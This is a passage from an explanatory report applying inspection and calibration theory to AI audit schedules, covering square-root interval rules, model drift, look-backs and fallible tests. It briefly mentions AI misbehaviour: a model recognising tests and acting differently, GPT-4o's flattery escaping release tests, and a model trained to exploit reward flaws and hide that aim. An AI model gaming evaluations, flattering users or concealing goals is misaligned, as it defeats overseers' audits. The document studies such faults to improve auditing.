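The same rule follows more quickly from comparing two daily costs. Checks cost c1/T per day, and undetected failures cost about c2 × λT/2 per day, because λT/2 is the unavailability. As T grows, the first cost falls and the second rises, and their sum is lowest where they are equal. Nakagawa points out that the formula has the same form as the classic rule for how long a shop should wait between orders of stock.

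Suppose an audit costs $50,000, an undetected failure costs $20,000 a day, and failures occur once every 200 days on average (all assumed figures). The approximation gives an audit interval of √(2 × 50,000 × 200/20,000) = √1,000, or about 32 days, and the exact equation gives 31. At that interval, audits and undetected failures together cost about $3,100 a day, compared with about $10,900 a day with one audit a year.

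The provider needs only a rough estimate of λ. If the estimate is four times too high or too low, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, and the total cost is only about 25% above the minimum. However, estimates for AI models could be much less accurate. An error of a factor of 100 would raise the total cost to about five times the minimum.

### When failures come 100 times as often

Suppose the same model fails every two days on average instead of every 200. The approximation gives an interval of 3.2 days, and the exact equation gives 2.5 days. Failures are 100 times as frequent, but the provider audits only about 12 times as often, and the share of time the model spends in undetected failure rises from 7% to 43%.

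This schedule is worse than never auditing. It costs about $28,600 a day, of which $20,000 is for audits and $8,600 is from failures. A provider that never audited would lose at most $20,000 a day, because that is the daily cost of an ongoing failure.

The oddity comes from what Barlow, Hunter and Proschan chose to minimise in this version of the problem, which is the total cost up to the discovery of one failure. If nobody ever looked, that total would be infinite, so some schedule always wins. For a system that the operator repairs and returns to service, the average cost per day is usually a better measure. Leaving out the cost of repair, the best interval then satisfies

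1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = λc1/c2

The left side never reaches 1, so the equation has no solution if λc1/c2 is 1 or more, which means that a check costs at least c2/λ. Zacks and Fenske also conclude that further inspections are not warranted in this case. In the fast example, finding and repairing a failure gives the provider an average of two more days with a working model, worth $40,000, but the audit costs $50,000. In the slow example, the provider gets an average of 200 days, worth $4 million, and the best interval is 33 days instead of 31.

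$50,000 audits are the wrong remedy for a model that breaks every two days, but the provider shouldn't just leave it running. Both equations depend on the costs and the failure rate only through λc1/c2, so cutting the cost of a check from $50,000 to $500 would exactly offset a hundredfold rise in failures. The provider would run the check about every seven and a half hours, and the total cost would return to $3,100 a day. This assumes that the $500 check finds everything the $50,000 audit would, which is unlikely. The provider could also make failures rarer, or restrict what the model can do so that each day of failure costs less.

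### When nobody knows the failure distribution

All of this requires F, and AI providers rarely have it. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, made the problem easier by treating the checks as a continuous density n(t), the number per unit of time at age t. If the loss is proportional to the delay, the best density is

n(t) = √(c2h(t)/(2c1))

where h(t) is the failure rate at that age. This is the square-root rule applied afresh at each moment.

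Keller also gave a minimax solution for an unknown F, meaning the schedule whose worst case is least bad. In this framework a failure at time t costs c1N(t) + c2/(2n(t)), where N(t) is the number of checks made so far. If failures at some ages cost more than at others, the worst possible F would put all the failures at those ages. The minimax schedule therefore makes the cost the same at every age. For a model that the provider will retire after L days, that works out as

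n(t) = ½√(c2/(c1(L − t)))

The formula no longer includes the failure rate. With the same assumed costs and a one-year deployment, there are 12 audits. The first comes after 58 days, and each later interval is five days shorter than the one before. A provider that knew failures came once in 200 days would audit about as many times but would space the audits evenly.

The audits bunch towards the end because a late failure comes on top of the cost of all the earlier audits, and faster detection has to offset that spending. Nothing suggests that the model is more likely to fail then, so a provider might reasonably prefer even spacing. It could also use whatever it does know about when failures occur. *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known* (Kander and Raviv, 1974) derives a minimax schedule from two facts, that the failure rate rises with age and that a given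 percentage of units fail by a given date.

Keller's formula assumes that a failure lasts half an interval on average. But someone who knows the timetable can cause a failure just after a check, so that it lasts the whole interval. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a taxpayer who resumes paying shortly before the inspector arrives, and argues that such checks must be random. With a constant failure rate, the best purely random schedule has an average interval of √(c1/(λc2)), or 22 days in the audit example. It costs about 41% more than the best fixed schedule, because random intervals are uneven and more failures fall in the long ones. Random checks may be worth the extra cost if a provider could tidy up before an outside auditor's visit, but they don't help if the model recognises the test itself.

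Sometimes the operator has a reasonable estimate of F and only wants to avoid the trial and error. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared the optimum with three shortcuts, using a gamma lifetime with a mean of 200 time units, a cost of 20 per check and a cost of 1 per time unit of undetected failure.

| Policy | How it sets the checks | First check | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
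| Barlow, Hunter and Proschan | Exact condition | 122.9 | 95.11 |
| Nakagawa and Yasui | Exact condition, worked backwards from a late check | 126.2 | 95.13 |
| Munford and Shahani | Equal chance of failure in each interval | 130.7 | 95.39 |
| Kaio and Osaki | Density of checks, developed from Keller's | 113.9 | 95.54 |

The schedule from the worst of the three shortcuts costs less than 0.5% more than the optimum, and Kaio and Osaki recommend using whichever shortcut is convenient. The exact method is also sensitive to the time of the first check. When they moved that check from 122.89 to 122.94, the fourteenth moved by more than 60 time units, yet the expected cost rose by only 0.1%.

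But all four policies used the true distribution, so the comparison doesn't show how any of them would do with a wrong one. An AI provider's effort is better spent on estimating the failure rate and the costs than on choosing among these methods.

### Two applications to AI

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, apply similar reasoning to AI that reads mammograms. They ask how long an insurance contract should run before the insurer and the provider renew it and the model is retrained. They treat the rate at which the model gets worse as known, so they are choosing when to repair it rather than when to inspect it for failures.

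In their model, the AI's ability to separate healthy from sick patients decays as e^(−δt). Under slow drift, δ is 0.10 a year and the AI keeps about 90% of that ability after a year. Under fast drift, δ is 0.60 and it keeps about 55%. As the AI worsens, so does the firm's tail risk, meaning its average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Let e(t) be the cost per unit of time of carrying the extra tail risk. If a renewal costs C and restores the original quality, renewing every T months has an average cost of

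[C + ∫₀^T e(t) dt] / T

This average is lowest when e(T) rises to equal it. The firm should therefore renew once the current monthly cost of drift reaches the average monthly cost since the last renewal, including the cost of renewal.

Renewal is assumed to cost 5% of the initial tail risk. For a screening service with 50,000 examinations a year, that risk is $22 million, so renewal costs $1.1 million. If nobody adjusts the AI in between, the best time to renew is after 25.4 months under slow drift and 11.5 months under fast drift. Drift that is six times as fast shortens the interval by a factor of only 2.2. For diagnostic examinations of women with symptoms or suspicious scans, the best intervals are 32.0 months under slow drift and 25.4 months under fast drift.

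The firm can also recalibrate the AI by changing the score above which it flags a scan. In the diagnostic setting, recalibration lengthens the best interval under slow drift to 46.5 months. Under fast drift, never renewing is cheapest, because the extra risk never grows large enough to justify the cost of retraining. This is probably because a poor classifier with a cautious threshold flags nearly everyone, which limits its most expensive errors.

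The model counts only the firm's losses, so its recommended threshold shouldn't be read as advice about patients. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. At that threshold, the screening service would miss about 131 cancers a year and pay claims on 2.6 of them. The same problem affects any audit schedule based on a provider's own costs. If the provider in the earlier example bore only 2% of the harm, c2 would fall from $20,000 to $400 a day, and the exact equation would give an interval of 189 days instead of 31.

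The other application is placing checks along a sequence of steps, such as the stages of a factory line or of an AI model's reasoning. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that the information the final result contains about a step falls exponentially with the number of steps after it. The hardest error to trace is therefore the one with the most steps between it and the next checkpoint. If every stage obscures the evidence equally, even spacing makes that error as easy to trace as possible. If some stages obscure it more, it is best to place each checkpoint as far along as the remaining information allows, which puts more checks where information is lost fastest. Emadi minimises the number of samples needed to find the faulty step, so the result doesn't give an interval in days.

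### Losses that no repair reverses

The 1963 model assumes that loss grows in proportion to delay, which is probably the assumption that fits AI least well. Loss may instead grow with the square of the delay, for example when word of a gap in a safeguard spreads. The best interval then follows a cube root instead of a square root, so a hundredfold rise in failures would justify only about 4.6 times as many audits.

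*Suboptimal Poisson checking processes with a bounded loss function* (1997) also covers the case in which loss increases with delay up to a threshold and then stays constant. Suppose a failed filter lets an intruder copy everything worth copying within a week, at a loss of $20,000 a day. If the filter fails once every 200 days, the losses average at most $700 a day. Weekly audits would cost over $7,000 a day and halve the losses at best. In general, no audit schedule saves as much as it costs if the damage is complete in less time than the square-root interval, which is 32 days in this example.

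An irreversible loss is different again. Repairing the Anthropic model that published a malicious package would not have removed it from the systems that had downloaded it. To see the effect on the schedule, suppose that any failure left undetected for w days causes an additional one-off loss of L. If T is longer than w, a share 1 − w/T of failures last that long, and the average daily cost is about

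c1/T + λc2T/2 + λL(1 − w/T)

If T is no longer than w, an audit always comes in time and the last term disappears. With the earlier figures and an assumed L of $100 million, the best intervals are:

| Time from failure to irreversible loss | Best audit interval | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No such loss | 32 days | $3,200 |
| 7 days | 7 days | $7,500 |
| 2 days | 2 days | $25,100 |
| 1 hour | 24 days | $502,000 |
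| None, loss is immediate | 32 days | $503,000 |

The best interval shrinks with the time available, w, until w falls to c1/(λL), or 2.4 hours. Below that, auditing often enough to prevent the loss costs more than the loss does, and the cheapest schedule jumps back to roughly what it would be if there were no catastrophe to prevent. **The cheapest schedule can therefore be almost the same for a harmless system and for one that causes irreversible damage within the hour.** If each check cost $500, the break-even point would be about a minute and a half.

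Nobody will know w in advance, so it may be more realistic to suppose that each day of undetected failure carries a chance ν of the irreversible loss, just as the mains may fail on any day while a hospital's generator is dead. This adds νL to c2. If ν is one in a thousand (an assumed figure), c2 rises from $20,000 to $120,000 a day and the interval falls to 13 days. The chance of the $100 million loss is then about 1.2% a year.

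Minimising an average cost makes sense for an operator who will go through many failures and repairs, because savings in good years offset losses in bad ones. If the loss would end the company or kill people, there may be no later years to average over. The operator can then go back to setting a fixed limit on the chance that the protection has failed when it is needed, as in the failure-finding formula. This approach, which Nakagawa's chapter includes for a standby generator, avoids putting a price on the disaster.

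Such a limit can be expensive. Keeping the chance of irreversible loss in the AI example below one in 10,000 a year would require an audit every 2.6 hours. At $50,000 each, the audits would cost about $167 million a year, more than the loss they are meant to prevent. At $500 each, they would cost about $1.7 million a year.

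## Gradual drift and how long an evaluation stays valid

The schedules described so far assume that an item works until some moment and has failed from then on. A grocer's spring scale may never fail this way. As the spring slackens, the scale might be off by 2 grams this year and 5 grams next year, but it still weighs things. The grocer's information gets worse, because last year's check against a known weight is a poorer guide to today's readings.

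AI evaluations go out of date in a similar way. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for when a claim that was true at release stops being true, even though the agent never failed a release test. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that the evidence for a stable classifier may last for years, while an agent in a shifting market may need re-certification within weeks. An auditor needs a measured rate of change to choose a re-certification date within that range. Calibration laboratories routinely have to estimate such rates.

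### How laboratories set a calibration interval

To calibrate an instrument, a laboratory compares its readings with a reference of known value and records the difference. The international advice on how often to do this is *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, 2022), published jointly by the international organizations for laboratory accreditation (ILAC) and legal metrology (OIML). It defines instrumental drift as a continuous or incremental change in readings that comes from the instrument itself, not from a change in the quantity being measured. Drift in an AI system is a broader idea because it includes changes in users and inputs.

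ILAC and OIML don't prescribe a calibration interval. They say a technically competent person should set the first one by estimating how long the instrument will probably stay within its permitted error after a calibration. That person should consider the manufacturer's advice, published data on similar devices, how heavily and in what conditions the laboratory will use the instrument, and any tendency to wear or drift. New instruments need more frequent calibration to reveal any trend.

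After that, the laboratory adjusts the interval according to results. The simplest of the five methods is the "staircase". Suppose a thermometer may be wrong by at most 0.5 °C, and the laboratory sets a threshold at 80% of that, or 0.4 °C. If the error at the yearly calibration is 0.2 °C, the laboratory can wait 15 months before the next one. If the error is 0.45 °C, the thermometer is still within tolerance, but the laboratory schedules the next calibration sooner. An AI auditor could use this method only by recording scores, because a "pass" alone doesn't distinguish a model in the middle of its permitted range from one at the edge.

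In the second method, the laboratory plots results over time on a control chart and calculates the average drift and the scatter. The third counts hours of use instead of calendar time. The fifth applies statistics to large groups of identical instruments. It suits instruments that drift independently, so it would not suit a thousand copies of one AI model.

The fourth method is a quick check of a few critical readings, perhaps every day, with a purpose-built device that the guidelines call a "black box". If the instrument fails the check, it goes back for a full calibration. An instrument that passes may still be wrong in some way the black box doesn't measure, and the black box can itself drift, so it needs its own calibration interval. When an auditor uses one AI model to grade another, the grader can likewise miss some errors and drift over time.

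### Everything since the last good check

When a calibration finds an instrument out of tolerance, nobody knows when it went out, so every measurement since the last good calibration is in doubt. ILAC and OIML therefore warn against extremely long intervals, after which a laboratory might have to recall many reported results or repeat the work.

US federal rules for clinical laboratories legally require this look-back. Under eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, a laboratory whose control or calibration samples give unacceptable results must evaluate all patient results from the failed run and since the last acceptable run. The laboratory must verify its calibration at least every six months, but it must generally also run control samples each day it tests patients. A failed control sample therefore puts about a day's results in doubt instead of six months' worth.

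A laboratory must also look back when a patient's cervical slide shows cancer or a high-grade lesion. It must re-examine any of that patient's slides from the previous five years that were read as normal and are still available. If it finds a discrepancy that affects current care, it must tell the patient's doctor and issue an amended report.

A look-back can become very large, as one did in New Jersey. Every six months, the state police calibrated the breath testers they used on drivers. According to New Jersey Courts, prosecutors charged a police coordinator with neglecting required measurements and falsely certifying that the calibrations had followed procedure. In 2018 the state's highest court ruled that results from machines calibrated without a particular type of thermometer were inadmissible. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019) put the number of drink-driving cases involved at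 20,667, with findings of guilt in over 13,000 of them. The court was still dealing with the lapse five years later, in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024).

If an audit finds that a model has drifted below its standard, then by the same reasoning every output since the last clean audit is in doubt. At an assumed ten million requests a day, a failed monthly audit could put 300 million answers in doubt. A provider can re-check some of them, such as code that a customer is still running, but it can't take back advice that a user has already followed.

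Unlike a laboratory, which cannot test a thermometer as it was last March, a provider that keeps its old model versions can audit them now. If a fault entered with one version and stayed, the provider can find that version by binary search, testing the middle version and then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Eight audits would be enough to search the 144 versions that Cursor could produce in a month. The provider would also need the instructions and memory that went with each version, and a record of which version answered which request.

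Companies that build products on someone else's model usually lack such records because, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, providers can update a model silently. Anthropic's routing bug affected at most 16% of requests to one model, but a customer who couldn't tell which requests were affected would have had to re-check everything.

The cost of looking back is a reason to audit more often. If a provider gives v answers a day and re-checking each one costs b, the look-back adds 2bv to c2, the daily cost of failure in the square-root formula for the cheapest schedule. The factor of 2 arises because a sudden failure lasts half an audit interval on average, but the look-back covers the whole interval. In the earlier example, with $50,000 audits and one failure every 200 days, c2 was $20,000. If we assume the provider has to re-check a million answers a day at one cent each, c2 becomes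 $40,000 and the best interval falls from 32 days to 22.

### How quickly a reading goes stale

For gradual drift, the calculation starts from uncertainty instead of a failure rate. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat an agent's true reliability as a hidden state that evaluations measure with some error. Just after an evaluation, the estimate of that state has variance P. Each week the state then moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The variances of independent movements add up, so after s weeks the uncertainty is

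P + qs

The scale's drift is a random walk, so nobody can predict its direction. If the scale always drifted the same way at the same speed, the grocer could subtract the expected error. The standard deviation of a random walk grows with the square root of time, so, apart from the initial P, uncertainty after four weeks is twice what it was after one.

Suppose the provider cares about changes of size D. Once the standard deviation of the estimate has grown to D, the old reading can no longer show whether a change of that size has happened. Setting P + qs equal to D² gives the information horizon:

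s = (D² − P)/q

With P = 0.003, q = 0.0074 and D = 0.2, the horizon is about five weeks. Doubling D to 0.4 extends the horizon to 21 weeks, so an evaluation stays informative about large changes much longer than about small ones.

A new evaluation of n sessions has its own sampling variance, σ²/n, where σ² is the variance between sessions. The combined variance is then

1/[1/(P + qs) + n/σ²]

After two weeks in this example, the old estimate has a variance of about 0.018. A new batch of 300 sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.89 between sessions, has a variance of about 0.0026, so the old evidence gets about 13% of the weight in the combined estimate. Auditors who pool evidence across versions with a power prior have to choose by judgement how much to discount the old evidence. Here the discount follows from q, provided that someone has measured q.

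The cheapest interval balances the cost of evaluating against the cost of acting on stale information. Let c be the cost of an evaluation and h the number of weeks between evaluations. Zhang and Esposito assume that the loss from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error, and call its weight κ. Drift adds an average variance of qh/2 over the interval, so the weekly cost is

c/h + κ(P + qh/2)

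If P hardly depends on h, this is lowest at

h = √(2c/(κq))

The formula has the same square-root form as the schedule for sudden failures. For example, suppose q is 0.0074 (a weekly standard deviation of 0.086), c is $5,000 and κ is $200,000. With that κ, an error of 0.1 costs $2,000 a week and an error of 0.2 costs $8,000. The cheapest interval is √(10,000/1,480), or about 2.6 weeks, at which evaluation and drift each cost about $1,900 a week. P depends slightly on h, but with batches of 300 sessions the full formula shortens the interval by only about 1%.

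### Fourteen batches of job interviews

The value of q in that example comes from Zhang and Esposito's study of Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1, roughly 32,000 to 91,000 a week. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight, using a nine-part checklist that included latency, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. The average of the nine scores is an index measured in standard deviations across recordings.

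Most of the explained variation in scores came from differences between reviewers. The batch an interview belonged to explained 1.4% of the variation in the index, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewer B, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A. But B flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session, less often than A did (2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0%). The two mostly agreed on whether an event had happened, such as the video freezing, but disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause was too long.

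Adding a strict reviewer hid an improvement in the agent. The raw scores showed almost no trend, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' severity from the agent's performance because reviewer A scored every batch and reviewer B scored about half of each batch from May onwards. Both reviewers scored the same agent within a batch, so the difference between their scores measures their difference in severity. A's scores also link the months before May to the later ones. After adjusting for severity, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

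The adjustment assumes that the gap between the reviewers stayed constant. The gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90, more than chance would explain, but A's scores alone show a similar improvement. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, no one could tell from the data. Changing the version of a model that does the grading raises the same problem, because the new version is in effect a new reviewer. An auditor who changes graders should have the old and new versions score some of the same answers.

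The rise in the index also hid a temporary increase in the rate of critical failures, which went from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in May and then fell to 2.5%. After a large software release on 12 April, the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations, but the critical failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito treat this as a coincidence in timing, because each comparison uses only four batches. Some of the critical failures may also have been recording faults, since a second recording could overwrite the first when a candidate reconnected. Even so, the episode supports a principle in *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for AI evaluation, that "every intervention is a new claim" and needs its own evidence.

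The firm released software to production three times in the period. Zhang and Esposito estimated q twice, first from all the movement between batches and then only from intervals without a release. The weekly standard deviation was 0.075 across all intervals and 0.086 across those without a release, so most of the measured movement happened between logged releases.

They give three possible causes. Someone may have changed the configuration outside the code repository, the supplier may have updated the underlying model under the same name, or the candidates may have changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the recordings didn't identify the job each interview was for. The estimate therefore measures movement that the firm's records don't explain, whatever its source.

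With D set at 0.20, the size of the change around the April release, the estimated horizon is about five weeks. Fourteen batches don't determine q precisely, though, and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Zhang and Esposito did not compute an optimal interval, because they had observed neither the cost of a batch nor κ. With the assumed costs from the earlier example, the results would be:

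| Weekly standard deviation of drift | Information horizon | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041 (low end of the 95% interval) | 21 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 0.086 (best estimate) | 5 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 0.180 (high end) | 1 week | 1.2 weeks |

The horizon varies by a factor of about 20, but the cheapest interval varies by a factor of less than five because it depends on the square root of q. A firm that evaluated every 2.6 weeks would pay about 29% more than the minimum for evaluation and drift together if the true value of q were at either end of its range. A firm can therefore choose a reasonable interval even when it doesn't know how long a particular result will stay valid.

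The cost of a batch is probably the easier of the two missing numbers to estimate. The firm paid its reviewers an average of $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. That leaves out engineers' time and may include work on pre-release recordings. If c is $3,600, the formula gives the firm's fortnightly schedule when κ is about $243,000, which means that an error of 0.20 costs nearly $10,000 a week. A manager may find it easier to judge whether that weekly cost is realistic than to estimate κ from scratch.

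### A smooth formula fitted to jumps

Zhang and Esposito report a serious problem with their own horizon. The index moved in a few steps, one around the April release, one in late May and one around the late-July releases, rather than drifting a little each week. No logged release explains the May step. When they also let the index jump freely in late May, the estimated drift in the remaining weeks was zero, and a constant state fitted the data (p = 0.50).

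A rough calculation shows that the weekly drift rate is little more than that one step averaged over the study. The step, at the start of June, was the largest shift in the index, at 0.34 standard deviations. About 16 weeks of the study fell in intervals between batches with no release. One step of 0.34 in 16 weeks gives a variance of 0.34²/16 = 0.0072 a week, almost the same as the drift model's estimate of 0.0074.

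One step in 16 weeks is too little data to show how often steps happen. If they arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every three weeks to one every twelve years. The data also do not rule out smooth drift. After Zhang and Esposito set the May step aside, the upper limit for the weekly standard deviation was 0.151, above their original estimate of 0.086. The critical failure rate seems to have changed more gradually. Its weekly standard deviation was 0.67 percentage points even without the step, although this was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16).

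The formula for the cheapest interval still holds if the drift comes in sudden steps of typical size J that arrive at a constant rate λ and are as likely to go up as down. Their variance also builds up steadily, at λJ² a week, so the average squared error after s weeks is still P + qs, with q = λJ². The average cost depends on q, as it does for smooth drift. Treating each step as a sudden failure that costs κJ² a week until someone finds it gives the same interval, 2.6 weeks in the example.

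If an agent changes in sudden steps, an evaluation result can become outdated at any time, rather than staying valid for a while and then gradually becoming less reliable. Under smooth drift, the chance that the agent has moved by more than 0.20 is only 2% after one week and 30% after five. If one step of 0.34 arrives every 16 weeks on average, the chance is 6% after one week and 27% after five. In the other 73% of cases, the five-week-old result is as good as on the day the firm obtained it. The horizon is then roughly the age at which relying on an old result becomes too risky, and even a week-old evaluation carries some risk.

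*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that deployed models can change in steps. The researchers monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for over four months. They sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent periods of 24 readings and flagged only very large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

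That rate works out at one change every 14 months, whereas the interviewing agent had a single unexplained step in 16 weeks. The two figures measure different things, because an agent's instructions, tools and users can also change, and a shift in token probabilities may have no effect that matters to a customer.

The method works much like the black box in the calibration guidelines. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on small open models, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning. If drift mostly comes in steps, a provider or customer could use such checks to decide when to pay for a full evaluation. But only 23% of the services that Chauvin's team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. The checks also can't detect a change in who uses the model, which is one of the three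 possible explanations for the late-May step.

### Why evaluation without repair has no value

The formula for the cheapest interval assumes that someone acts on each result. Zhang and Esposito prove that if a firm cannot adjust repairs in response to an evaluation, the expected loss from unreliability is the same with or without it, so the money spent on evaluation is wasted. This holds if the firm has no capacity for repairs or if it fixed the repair schedule in advance.

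More repair capacity doesn't always make evaluation more valuable. In one of their examples, an agent has one of two equally likely faults. The fault causes a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. A firm that can make only one repair and has to guess gains 4 on average (half of 10, minus 1). If an evaluation identifies the fault, the firm gains 9, so the information is worth 5. A firm that can make both repairs gains 8 without an evaluation and 9 with one, so the information is worth only 1.

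At micro1, repairs seem to be scarcer than findings. Findings arrived about every two weeks, but the production software changed only three times in five months. Critical failures kept rising for weeks after the April release, then fell. The change log contains no references to evaluations, so it's unclear how many repairs the evaluations prompted. A firm in this position might gain more from releasing repairs faster than from evaluating every week.

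The agent improved, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But every part of the service was evaluated, so Zhang and Esposito can't say how much of the improvement the program caused. In September there were 428 fewer interview tickets than there would have been at May's ratio of interview to technical tickets. They calculate that if each ticket costs the firm $100 to handle, the program would have to account for about 18% of that reduction to cover the reviewers' pay.

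"Repair" can include restoring an old version or withdrawing the agent from certain tasks. The proof also leaves out the look-back. A provider that cannot yet fix a model can still use an evaluation to warn customers and correct past outputs, as a laboratory can amend its reports while a faulty instrument is out of service. An outside auditor usually cannot repair the model, so its findings reduce harm only if the provider, a customer or a regulator acts on them.

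## Inspections that miss what they look for

Inspectors miss some faults, but the formulas for unavailability and for the cheapest schedule assume that an inspection finds every fault present. A mechanic probing a rivet hole may miss a short crack because the signal is faint, or because they have already checked hundreds of holes that shift.

The probability of detection is the chance that one inspection finds a fault that is there. For cracks it depends mainly on length, so engineers draw it as a curve. One common form is

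POD(a) = 1/[1 + (a₅₀/a)^s]

Here a is the length of the crack, a₅₀ is the length at which inspectors find half the cracks, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. If a₅₀ is 1 mm and s is 4 (both assumed), inspectors find 6% of half-millimetre cracks, 50% of 1 mm cracks and 94% of 2 mm cracks. The warning window therefore has no sharp beginning. An engineer who sets the "detectable" length at 2 mm accepts that inspectors will miss some cracks of that length.

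### Measuring detection with known cracks

According to the damage-tolerant design handbook on the website of AFGROW, a program for analysing crack growth, nobody can know the true probability-of-detection curve exactly. Engineers estimate it by giving inspectors representative parts with cracks of known size and counting how many they find. NASA has used a simple version, with all the cracks the same size, to qualify vendors. If an inspector finds 29 out of 29, engineers can be 95% confident that the probability of detection at that size is at least 90%, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. This is the rule of three applied to misses. An inspector who misses one crack needs to find 45 out of 46 for the same result. The Air Force prefers the handbook's other method, which uses cracks of many sizes and fits the whole curve to the results.

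Adding inspectors doesn't make up for having too few cracks. If ten people each examine the same 30 cracks, engineers get 300 results but learn about only 30 cracks. The number of cracks matters because, according to the handbook, two cracks of the same size can give different signals.

The crack length an inspection can detect depends heavily on the method. The handbook lists detectable lengths of 1.9 to 2.5 mm for a fluorescent dye that a mechanic applies by hand and looks for in the crack, and 0.13 to 0.25 mm for an automated eddy-current probe, which senses how a crack disturbs an electric current in the metal. At the growth rate in the earlier crack example, finding cracks at 0.25 mm instead of 2.5 mm would add about 7,700 cycles to the warning window.

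Cracks made for a trial may be easier or harder to find than those in an old aircraft. In a 2005 study that the FAA describes, inspectors tried 20 methods on structure from a retired Boeing 727 before engineers took it apart. The teardown revealed 422 cracks at 270 fastener sites, so the engineers could compare each method's findings with natural cracks. The FAA also describes a blind trial on composite panels, run at more than 25 airlines and maintenance depots, that recorded hits, misses and false calls (flaws reported where there are none).

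### What another look is worth

If one inspection finds a fault with probability p, and each inspection is independent of the others, the chance that n inspections all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.8, one inspection misses 20% of faults and three together miss 0.8%. Cracks also grow between inspections. In the earlier example, a 1 mm crack would grow to about 3.3 mm after 4,000 cycles, and the chance of finding it would rise from 50% to over 99% on the curve above.

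Some faults, however, are invisible to the method. A dye can't reveal a crack that lies below the surface, however often the mechanic applies it. If a share b of faults is invisible in this way, the miss rate is

b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n

| Inspections | Missed if all faults are visible | Missed if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

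With b = 0.1 and p = 0.8 (both assumed), the miss rate never falls below 10%. An operator who shortens the interval to fit five inspections into the warning window instead of three spends more but barely lowers the miss rate.

The average detection rate doesn't reveal this problem. In the second column of results, a single inspection finds 72% of faults. An engineer who knew only that figure and assumed that misses were independent would expect five inspections to miss 0.28^5, or about 0.2%, of faults. The true figure is nearly 60 times higher. To check whether misses are independent, the engineer has to inspect the same faults repeatedly and see whether the same ones are missed each time.

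For an AI audit, the invisible share includes every behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) notes that standard evaluations can test only for risks that people have already thought of. GPT-4o's flattery was invisible to OpenAI's release tests.

A second inspection method helps if it can detect faults that the first can't. Suppose each of two methods can't detect 10% of faults. Only 1% of faults escape both if the blind spots are unrelated, but 10% do if the blind spots coincide.

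### Fallible tests and the cheapest schedule

A fault that begins between inspections waits half an interval on average for the next one. If each inspection finds it with probability p, it takes 1/p inspections on average, so the fault lasts

τ(1/p − 1/2)

With p = 1 this is the familiar τ/2. With p = 0.5 it is three times as long. Putting this into the cost calculation gives a cheapest interval of about

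T = √(c1/[λc2(1 − b)(1/p − 1/2)])

where c1 is the cost of a check, c2 the daily cost of an undetected failure and λ the failure rate. In the earlier example, with $50,000 audits, a cost of $20,000 a day and one failure every 200 days, a perfect audit gave an interval of 32 days. If the audit finds 80% of faults at random, the interval falls to 26 days, and at 50% it falls to 18.

Faults that are invisible to the audit, by contrast, lengthen the best interval. If half of all faults are invisible and the audit finds 80% of the rest, the best interval is 37 days. Each audit can prevent less harm, so the provider should audit less often and spend the money saved on another kind of test.

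False alarms also lengthen the best interval between audits. Suppose 10% of audits of a sound model raise an alarm, and each alarm costs $200,000 because the provider withdraws the model needlessly. The effective cost of an audit rises from $50,000 to $70,000, and the best interval for an otherwise perfect audit rises from 32 days to 37. Monthly audits would add about one false alarm a year and daily audits about 36, while the model actually fails fewer than two times a year. Staff who receive 36 false alarms a year will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

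These formulas are approximations for a constant failure rate. Parmigiani's *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (1996) gives the exact solution for any failure distribution when tests take time and can miss a failure. A clean result from such a test does not prove that the item works. If the chance of failure is 15% before an audit that finds 80% of faults, a clean result lowers it to about 3.4%. That remaining chance carries over into the next interval, so the best time for the next check depends on the whole history so far. Parmigiani used dynamic programming, which judges each choice by the best schedule that could follow it. Ozekici and Pliska's *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (1991) uses the same technique for a system that deteriorates before it fails, with separate costs for false alarms.

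All of these methods need p as an input. AI auditors have only recently begun to measure it.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Such a model is called a model organism, and it serves the same purpose as the cracked specimen. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues used a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim.

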